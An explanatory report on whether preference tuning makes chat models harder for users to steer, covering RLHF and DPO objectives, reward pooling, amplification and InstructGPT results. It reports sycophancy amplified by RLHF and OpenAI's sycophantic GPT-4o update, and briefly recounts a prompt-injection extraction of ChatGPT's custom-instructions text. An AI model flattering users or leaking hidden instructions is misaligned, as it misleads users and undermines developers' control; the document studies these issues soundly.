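# Does preference tuning make chat models less steerable from version to version, and how could it be measured?

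## How chat models are tuned, updated and steered

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's requests in conversation, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, a step known as preference tuning. They release new versions every few months to replace the old ones. Many users report that newer versions ignore their instructions more often than older ones did, and some researchers think preference tuning is the cause. Others reply that this tuning made models follow instructions in the first place, or that the users and products changed and the models did not get worse.

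### From text prediction to a chat model

Developers first train a neural network to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, already has most of the finished product's knowledge, but it continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (all the training that comes after the base model), shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

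The second step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects good answers to sample prompts, written by people or generated by an existing model, and trains the base model to predict them, using the same calculation as before on different text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step in building InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method was also used for ChatGPT.

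Preference tuning comes third. Labellers compare the model's answers, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers to prompts. The chat model then answers further prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, and used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the preferences were mostly those of the labellers and the researchers, not of humanity at large. An individual user may well want something that this group would have marked down.

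Human judgement now often influences tuning indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published post-training recipe, uses an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its behaviour guidelines, and whether users like the answers.

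The fourth step is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. DeepSeek's R1 model made this approach famous, though DeepSeek used only about 5% of the model's computing for post-training (147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, against 2.8 million for pretraining the base model). Lambert reports that post-training's share at leading labs has been growing since. Some instructions are checkable too. A program can count words, so a lab can train a model to respect word limits at this stage. If a new version follows word limits better or worse, preference tuning may not be the reason.

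Real pipelines are messier than four steps in a row. Labs repeat stages, mix them, and collect fresh comparisons on each improved model.

### The preference-tuning objective

Preference tuning trades a reward against a penalty. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use the following form, here with the starting model labelled "ref":

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

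- $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, and $y$ is an answer to it.
- $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which preference tuning starts, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. It stays fixed.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward, in practice the reward model's score. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so the first term is the average score of the model's answers.
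- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly.
- $\beta$ sets the exchange rate. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty, and so more room to drift in pursuit of reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and the first earns one point more reward than the second. Moving to a 90/10 split raises the average reward by 0.4 and produces a divergence of about 0.37 from the starting model. With $\beta=1$, the penalty is also about 0.37, so the gain barely exceeds it. With $\beta=10$, the penalty falls to about 0.04, far below the gain. The argument that tuning erodes steerability centers on how far small differences in reward can shift a model.

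*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so a chat model whose answers drift too far from these can get high scores for bad text. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the chat model tends to converge on a single high-scoring answer.

The Bradley–Terry model links comparisons to scores, called rewards, by assuming that the chance a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If one answer's reward is a point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing rewards that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

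Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The best solution to the objective ties reward and probabilities together:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. A comparison between two answers to one prompt involves only the difference between their rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels, and what remains contains nothing but the two models' probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put that expression straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the chat model on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises the average of

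$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. The effect is to raise the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model currently has the order wrong. (The DPO paper defines $\beta$ the other way up, so that a larger value there means a stronger penalty. Comparing settings across papers requires some care.)

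DPO and RLHF share an objective but are not interchangeable in practice, because DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while RLHF scores answers the model generates during training. *Rufus-Air* cites this difference as the reason for choosing reinforcement learning over DPO.

### How users and developers steer

Users usually change a chat model's behaviour by telling it what they want. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* gives the example of a user who wants an email summarising a month of work and asks the model to write it as a burnt-out employee. A user can also paste in a few sample requests, each with the kind of answer they want, for the model to continue the pattern.

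Both methods last for one conversation at most. On 20 July 2023 OpenAI added custom instructions, which a user saves once and ChatGPT then applies to every conversation. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) describes a teacher who no longer has to repeat that the class is third-grade science, and a household that always needs its shopping list to cover six servings. The company warned that the model might overlook such instructions or apply them where they did not belong.

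OpenAI's Custom Instructions feature worked by placing text in front of the conversation. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*, relays the wording that a developer known as swyx extracted on launch day. The text introduced the user's profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests" and told the model to consider first whether the request was related to the profile. When a model seemed to ignore its user, it may therefore sometimes have been following OpenAI's added text.

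ChatGPT later added personality presets. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), it offered eight by November 2025, including Professional, Friendly, Quirky and Cynical, and the company was testing finer controls for warmth, concision and the number of emojis.

A company that builds a product on a chat model can steer it with a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. The system prompt may set a tone, supply today's date or confine the model to one subject. When it conflicts with the user's request, the model needs a rule for which to follow. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's own rules override the developer's instructions, which override the user's. If a cooking site's system prompt restricts the model to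 food, the model should therefore decline a user's request for help with a tax return.

### What steerability is

A model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt expresses no preference. Steerability is how reliably the model follows a user's explicit requests when they differ from that default.

Rafailov and colleagues present preference training as a way to gain steerability, by which they mean the developer's precise control over a model's behaviour. In this report, steerability means the user's control, which is limited to the prompt and the settings. A developer could gain control over a model while its users lose it.

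Recipes, which Dierking and colleagues also use as examples, illustrate these distinctions. Suppose a user asks for a week of dinners without mentioning a diet, and the model suggests chicken for Monday. That is a reasonable default. The user then says that she is vegan. The model is steerable on this point if it drops animal products from every recipe through to Sunday, and less so if cream turns up again on Thursday. If every recipe avoids meat and dairy but one calls for Worcestershire sauce, and the model cannot tell, even when asked directly, that the usual kind contains anchovies, it has a gap in capability. If she remarks that butter is surely vegan and the model agrees, the fault is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users who have not asked for it.

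A model's default answers can change without a change in its steerability, and vice versa. A model may always take the same side of a question when the prompt doesn't specify one, yet argue the other side well when asked. Evidence that tuned models have grown more alike in their default answers is therefore not enough to show that they have become harder to steer. Many studies of tuned models measure only the default answers.

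Lack of capability is harder to separate from lack of steerability, because either can lead a model to give a vegan user a recipe that isn't vegan. To tell them apart, one has to test whether the model can recognise a vegan recipe when asked to do only that. Sycophancy can hide a loss of steerability, since an agreeable model feels cooperative. A model that praises a draft when the user asked for harsh criticism is both being sycophantic and failing to follow the instruction.

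Some refusals do not count as a loss of steerability. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which it describes as "overridable starting points". Steerability, as used here, concerns only the defaults. A model is therefore no less steerable because it refuses to help build a bomb, but a new version that applied a hard rule to ordinary requests would be less steerable.

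In an example from OpenAI's launch post for GPT‑5.1, the user asks for every reply to have six words. GPT‑5 does this in its first and third replies but writes several sentences in the second, while GPT‑5.1 does it in all three. OpenAI chose the example to advertise the new version, so it is poor evidence of a trend, but it shows that a measure of steerability can be as simple as counting the replies that follow an explicit instruction.

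### What else changes between two versions

A new version of a chat model may use a new base model, or it may keep the old one and change only the post-training. New post-training alone can make a large difference. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its second version changed only the post-training, and its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

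Post-training bundles many changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, and each combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. The update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they produced a markedly sycophantic model. OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of how much each had contributed, so a user comparing two versions from outside has little chance of isolating the effect of preference tuning.

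Labs also deliberately train models to have a personality. Anthropic added what it calls character training with Claude 3, to instill traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. This changes the model's default personality, and Lambert notes that, as of mid-2026, public research had hardly explored its other effects.

A chat model's behaviour can also change when its weights don't. When the April 2025 update went wrong, OpenAI edited the system prompt on the Sunday night and began restoring the old model on the Monday, so for a short while the same model behaved differently. ChatGPT can route each request to one of several models, so two questions to "GPT‑5.1" may go to different ones. Memory adds information from earlier conversations to the current one; OpenAI has seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Until November 2025, a change to custom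 instructions affected only conversations started afterwards, so a user who edited them halfway through a chat would have seen no difference in that chat.

Users rarely have long to compare versions. After GPT‑5.1 arrived, OpenAI kept GPT‑5 available to paying subscribers for three months. Users who complain after such a period are comparing the current model with their memory of the older one.

### Four claims in one

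The complaint that preference tuning makes chat models less steerable from version to version combines four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Tuning lowers steerability.** This is a claim about cause. Testing it means taking one starting model, varying only the preference tuning, and measuring how well each result follows requests that depart from its default.
2. **Deployed versions show a decline.** This is a claim about history, whatever the cause. The natural test is a replay: running the same stored prompts through an older and a newer version.
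3. **The decline grows with model size.** If so, the problem should get worse as developers build larger models. The test needs models of several sizes that have had the same tuning.
4. **A change in users is not the cause.** New users may write vaguer prompts, and experienced ones may pile up longer and stricter instructions. Either could raise the rate of failure, and of complaint, with no change in the model.

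Preference tuning could reduce steerability without making chat models less steerable from version to version, because other training might restore what was lost. Newer versions could also become less steerable for other reasons, such as changes to system prompts or routing. A laboratory result on one small model therefore cannot establish what happened to ChatGPT. Nor is a falling score for ChatGPT enough to attribute the decline to preference tuning.

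## The view that preference tuning makes models harder to steer

Most researchers who hold this view work on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that can serve people with differing values. They accept that tuned models are more useful than base models. But they argue that preference tuning pushes a model towards one set of preferences and makes it worse at acting on any other, even when a user plainly asks for it.

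The complaint has two parts. Dierking and colleagues call the narrowing of a model's answers to neutral prompts "default collapse" and the weaker effect of explicit instructions "steerability loss."

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader idea, in-context steerability, which is the ability to use new information in the prompt, often a handful of examples, to override what the model would otherwise produce. For example, a user who wants an email in her own style might paste in a few old ones for the model to imitate. A translation request does not need this kind of steering, because the model already has a good idea of the right answer. On tasks that need steering, across three model families, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. However, these comparisons cover all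 of post-training, so they cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning.

The case against preference tuning in particular rests on a proposed mechanism with three steps. First, a single reward model represents the preferences of many people (pooling). Tuning then makes the model produce what a modest majority of them prefer almost every time (amplification). Finally, this shift carries over to prompts that ask for something else (spillover). Pooling and amplification have solid mathematical support, at least for an idealised model, but the support for spillover is weaker.

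### Pooling many people into one reward

A reward model normally has no input for who is asking, so it gives a response the same score for two people who send the same prompt but want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user. *Position: Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the same objection and calls for models that learn what each individual prefers.

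Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the pooled score represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the standard the annotator was applying. For example, a well-known Anthropic dataset mixes comparisons judged on helpfulness with comparisons judged on harmlessness.

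The main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so tuning teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of customers are well off and lose one unit of value each when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain ten units each. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of 1.2 units per customer. But the comparisons record only which answer each customer preferred, and 80% prefer the answer without the grant.

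Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved a general result. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model free to assign any score to any answer, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of judgements that favour $a$ over $b$. An answer's Borda count is its average success against all the alternatives. The rule comes from voting theory and tends to reward compromise.

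Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers short, medium, long, and the other 45% rank them medium, long, short. The short answer beats each of the others with 55% of the vote. The medium answer loses to the short one but beats the long one unanimously, so it averages 72.5% across the two comparisons, and the reward model scores it highest. Without the long answer, the short one would win.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda's rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate, and that it is sensitive to near-duplicates. This sensitivity matters because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

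Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that rewards fitted to pooled comparisons still rank answers by average utility if hidden context scatters people's opinions in the same way for every answer. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context matters far more for some answers than for others, as with the grant. More data may not help in such cases, because no method can always recover average utility from comparisons of this kind.

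Personalised reward models are one remedy, though the position paper warns that they risk manipulation and filter bubbles. Steerability is another remedy. Dierking and colleagues point out that personalising a perfectly steerable model would only require giving it the right context about the user.

### How tuning amplifies a modest majority

Preference tuning maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model can take any probabilities at all, this objective has an exact solution:

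$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so it cancels when one compares two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\times e^{\beta\,(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}$$

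Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Tuning therefore multiplies the odds on A by $1.5^{\beta}$. If the model starts with even odds, it gives A 60% of the time when $\beta=1$, which matches the annotators. When $\beta=10$, the multiplier is about 58, and the model gives A about 98% of the time and B only about 2%, although 40% of annotators preferred B.

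Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, a 51 to 49 split among annotators is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. With a penalty, the bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, as Xiao and colleagues assume, because the penalty ties the tuned model to the starting model. If the starting model gave A only 10% of the time, tuning with a penalty weight of $\beta=1$ would raise the figure to just 14%, although 60% of people prefer A.

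They propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the model's answers match the reward model's preferences. In their experiments on two open models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

In practice, the amplification can be worse than the formula gives. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In the example, A would then win every recorded comparison, and the gap could grow well beyond 0.41.

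Repeated rounds of tuning can also add up. If a developer tunes a model with $\beta=5$ and then tunes the result again with the same rewards and the same $\beta$, the exponents add, so the outcome is the same as one round with $\beta=10$. This is the most direct way tuning could make each version narrower than the last. It happens only if the new version inherits the old one's tuning, and a version built on a fresh base model may not. Without that inheritance, each version would be narrower than the last only if the tuning pressure grew stronger or the rewards became more one-sided each time.

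Research on sycophancy offers some evidence that amplification happens in practice. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

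They then generated several responses to each prompt, kept only the one with the highest score, and repeated this with more responses to choose from. As the number of responses rose, the model became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT‑4o update of April 2025, which was trained with an added reward from users' clicks, fits the same pattern.

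This finding partly supports and partly weakens the argument about steerability. It supports amplification, but the direction depends entirely on what the reward favours. The sycophantic model has also become more responsive to what the user wrote, though in an unhelpful way.

Default collapse may not be a fault. If 60% of users want A, 40% want B and nobody says which, a model that always gives A pleases 60% of them. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases only 52% ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4$). The majority's choice is therefore a sensible guess when a user wants a single answer to a vague question, though variety is useful for other requests, such as twenty story ideas. Dierking and colleagues agree that a narrow default can be a useful fallback, provided users can override it.

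### Whether the effect spills over to instructions

The argument so far covers a prompt that leaves the choice between A and B open, but steerability is about how the model responds when the user asks for B. In the exact solution, each prompt has its own rewards and starting probabilities, so the outcome on the neutral prompt doesn't affect the outcome on a request for B. The argument must therefore also assume that at least some of the reward gap in favour of A remains when the user asks for B.

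If the gap carries over in full, tuning can severely reduce steerability. A starting model that gives B 99% of the time when asked has odds of 99 to 1, and tuning divides those odds by $1.5^{\beta}$. The table compares this case with one in which half the gap carries over and one in which annotators reward compliance, so that 60% of them prefer B when the prompt asks for it.

| $\beta$ | Gives A on the neutral prompt | Gives B when asked: full gap carries over | Gives B when asked: half the gap carries over | Gives B when asked: 60% of annotators prefer B |
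|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 88% | 93% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 98% | 63% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 99.8% | 18% | 83% | over 99.9% |

Under weak pressure, the instruction protects the model's behaviour. With $\beta=1$, the default moves by ten percentage points, while compliance falls by half a point. Shapira and colleagues derived the general rule that, under weak pressure, the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting probability of the behaviour, so a model that is already confident barely changes. Under stronger pressure, the instruction no longer protects the behaviour. Between $\beta=10$ and $\beta=15$, compliance falls from 63% to 18% if the full gap applies, but the default hardly changes, so a developer who measured only the default would see little sign of the drop.

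Halpern and colleagues stress that reward models have to score responses to many prompts unlike those that annotators saw. If few of the comparisons involved users asking for B, the scores on such prompts are extrapolations. A reward model that has learned to score A highly on neutral prompts may then keep doing so when the user has asked for B.

The difficulty in steering could also come from the chat model itself. It uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that makes A more likely on neutral prompts also changes the weights that produce its answers to requests for B. Sorensen and colleagues similarly speculate that tuning creates "very strong priors that are difficult to override". They also mention too much training on tasks with a single right answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks as possible causes. They left testing all these explanations to future work.

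Annotators can also dislike what the user asked for. Someone who compares two reviews of a poem may prefer the kinder one, even though the user asked for brutal honesty. A reward model that correctly learns this preference will give higher scores to responses that don't follow the instruction.

One objection to this view is that annotators normally see the prompt, so an explicit instruction supplies context that would otherwise be hidden from the reward model. Suppose a student tells the admissions chatbot that her family cannot afford college. A well-off annotator who found the Pell Grant irrelevant to himself can see that it matters to her, and will probably prefer the answer that mentions it. With only two possible answers and a reward model that fits the annotators well, tuning reduces compliance only if most annotators prefer the answer that ignores the request. If most prefer the compliant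 answer, the same exponential that removed B from the default answers makes the model more reliable at giving B on request.

It is hard to imagine most annotators preferring a response that ignores a plain request, such as a word limit or a vegan recipe. It is easier to imagine them preferring one that ignores a request for an unpopular opinion, a harsh tone or an odd style. So if spillover is real, the losses should show up mainly in requests that annotators rarely saw or did not like, and much less in everyday formatting. This mechanism fits complaints that newer models will not drop a particular manner better than it fits general complaints that they "ignore instructions".

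Steerability also depends on who rates the answers. The person who wrote a prompt knows best whether an answer did what they asked, which suggests that developers should let users rate the answers to their own prompts. But Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic, since users who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers consistent with it. If they are right, the feedback that best protects steerability may also increase sycophancy the most.

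Supporters of this view concede part of the case against it. Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), finds that base models are better at steering but less usable because they follow instructions poorly. Both can be true because he and his colleagues measure steering largely by how well a model picks up a pattern from examples. A model could lose some of that ability and still become much better at doing what a user tells it in words. To test whether tuning also makes models worse at obeying explicit requests, Dierking and colleagues have run controlled experiments that vary the tuning and measure the effect.

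### Average usefulness is not steerability

A separate dispute is about how well RLHF serves a varied population on average. Gölz and colleagues measure this by distortion, which is the best average utility any permitted model could achieve divided by the average utility of the tuned model. A distortion of 1 means the tuned model does as well as any permitted model could, and a distortion of 2 means users get half the average utility they could have had. The results describe the worst case over all possible populations.

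In their set-up each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a parameter, here called $k$, sets how reliably people choose the answer they like better. (They write it as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the drift penalty.) If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is about 2.5 for $k=5$. Comparisons do not carry enough information about how strongly people feel to do better. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which works from the pairwise preferences directly and never fits a single reward, achieves this bound. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues found cases in which the distortion grows exponentially with $k$.

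Their bad case has three answers. Most people love answer C, mildly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B. Almost all the comparisons pit A or B against C. Both usually lose, but B wins slightly more often because the minority likes it so much, so it gets a higher reward than A. The starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on drift keeps tuning from making C common. RLHF therefore makes the model produce B rather than A, even though B is worthless to nearly everyone.

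Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, replied that the exponential loss is not inherent in RLHF but comes from a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those that the starting model produces. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and the reply takes up a case that the earlier one left open. They analysed a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative setting, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to $k\times B$, where $B$ limits how far the two sets of answers differ, on a logarithmic scale. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. In their plain-language summary, they conclude that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users differ.

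This is a good answer to the claim that pooling makes RLHF useless for a diverse public, but how far it applies to a given product depends on the data. The mismatch stays small if a lab collects fresh comparisons of its current model's answers, but may not if the lab borrows someone else's reward model, as the *Rufus-Air* recipe does.

But the reply does not settle whether a model is steerable, because distortion compares a model only with other models that treat everyone who sends the same prompt alike. When 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a model that always gives A has an average score of 0.6, counting a satisfied user as 1 and a dissatisfied one as 0. That is the highest score possible for a model that cannot tell the users apart, so its distortion on this prompt is 1, the best possible value. If the users who want B could ask for it and get it, the average would rise to 1.0. Yet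 a model that honours such requests and one that ignores them have the same distortion on the neutral prompt.

One could apply the measure to the prompt that contains the request. Nearly everyone who writes "give me B" wants B, so a model that served those users well on average would also be steerable. In that case, Oko and colleagues' results would favour RLHF, provided the annotators judge as those users would. But the spillover argument depends on how preferences learned on one prompt carry over to another, and Gölz and colleagues deliberately set this aside and analyse one prompt at a time.

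Averages over all prompts can also hide a loss of steerability. If 5% of prompts ask for something other than the default, a model that failed all of them would lose at most 0.05 in average satisfaction on the scale from 0 to 1. A small improvement in its default answers to the other 95% could more than offset that, so the average would rise even though the model failed every request to depart from the default.

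## The view that preference tuning makes models easier to steer

Developers adopted preference tuning because base models, which continue a prompt instead of answering it, were hard to steer. Defenders of preference tuning compare tuned models with base models and find a large gain in control. They also expect further tuning to help, because people comparing two answers usually prefer the one that follows the prompt.

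Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) relays an example from Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI. If a user asked GPT-3, the company's base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might turn to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story requests instead of a story. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, wrote the story.

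### The InstructGPT study

OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well they spotted harmful or sensitive content. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the data contained plenty of the disagreement that worries critics of pooling.

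The labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, the labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Better prompting of GPT-3 reduced this to 71%. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the comparison used the better text.

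Those figures measure overall preference, but the results on explicit constraints matter more for steerability. Labellers recorded whether each answer satisfied the constraints in the prompt, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", and InstructGPT did so more often than GPT-3. It also missed the task altogether less often. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the tuned models were easier to control. However, they were comparing InstructGPT with the base model, so supervised fine-tuning may explain part of the improvement. Preference tuning did improve overall quality, as labellers preferred InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning alone 73% of the time.

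The study's tests of toxic language support this view more strongly than the paper suggests. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. So tuning hardly changed the default, but it widened the range that a user could reach by asking, in both directions. This is evidence against the claim that tuning weakens the effect of unpopular requests, because few labellers can have liked the toxic answers. But OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, so a lab that told its labellers to mark such answers down should expect a different result.

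Tuning also made InstructGPT's first versions worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning that better behaviour on users' tasks came with a loss of ability elsewhere. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model cut the reward substantially, and scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the process worked better. It raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though scores on the other three tasks stayed below.

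These were losses of capability, which a user could not have recognized as failures to follow instructions. Other failures were closer to a loss of control. InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, which is unsurprising given that over 96% of its training data was English. It also struggled with instructions that combined several constraints, such as "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", and with requests for a set number of sentences.

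By January 2022 OpenAI had made InstructGPT models the default on its API for developers. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users could hardly reach by prompting. The training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. If this account is right, tuning mainly made the model's existing abilities easier for users to reach.

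### Why compliance earns reward

Labellers see the prompt, so an answer can earn reward simply by complying with it. If the prompt asks for two paragraphs, they will usually prefer an answer with two to one with five. This pressure competes with the one that critics stress, the labellers' general taste for one kind of answer, and a single formula can hold both. Let A be the answer that labellers like best when the prompt expresses no preference, and let B be the answer that this user has asked for. Write $g$ for the reward advantage that A keeps because labellers like it, and $c$ for the reward that B gains by complying. If the two simply add, the exact solution to the tuning objective gives

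$$\text{odds of B after tuning}=\text{odds of B before tuning}\times e^{\beta(c-g)}$$

Tuning raises adherence when $c$ is larger than $g$ and lowers it when $c$ is smaller. The strength of the tuning, $\beta$, affects only how much adherence changes.

Suppose a starting model gives B 70% of the time when asked for it. Labellers prefer A's style by 60 to 40 on a neutral prompt, but 90% would choose the compliant answer if the two differed only in compliance. When the prompt asks for B, the odds that labellers prefer B are therefore 9 divided by 1.5, or 6 to 1. Tuning with $\beta=1$ raises adherence from 70% to 93%, and $\beta=2$ raises it to 99%. The result is different if the user asks for a brutal review, labellers prefer kind reviews by 80 to 20, and only 70% would choose the compliant answer if compliance were the only difference. Adherence then falls from the same 70% to 58% with $\beta=1$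 and to 44% with $\beta=2$.

So both views can be right about different requests, and the dispute is mainly about how often $c$ exceeds $g$ in real preference data. Defenders think it nearly always does, because most instructions are about everyday matters such as length and format.

The critics' point about shared weights can also support this view, because training on prompts with instructions may make a model more likely to follow other instructions that no labeller ever saw. Ouyang and colleagues found signs of this in InstructGPT, which could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in its tuning data. They gave examples but did not measure the effect.

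The mechanism applies less well to successive versions, because the size of the gain depends on how often the starting model fails. In the first example, a model that already complies 99% of the time would improve only to 99.8%. A big improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT therefore gives little reason to expect one between two recent chat models, and small losses on unpopular requests could outweigh any remaining gain.

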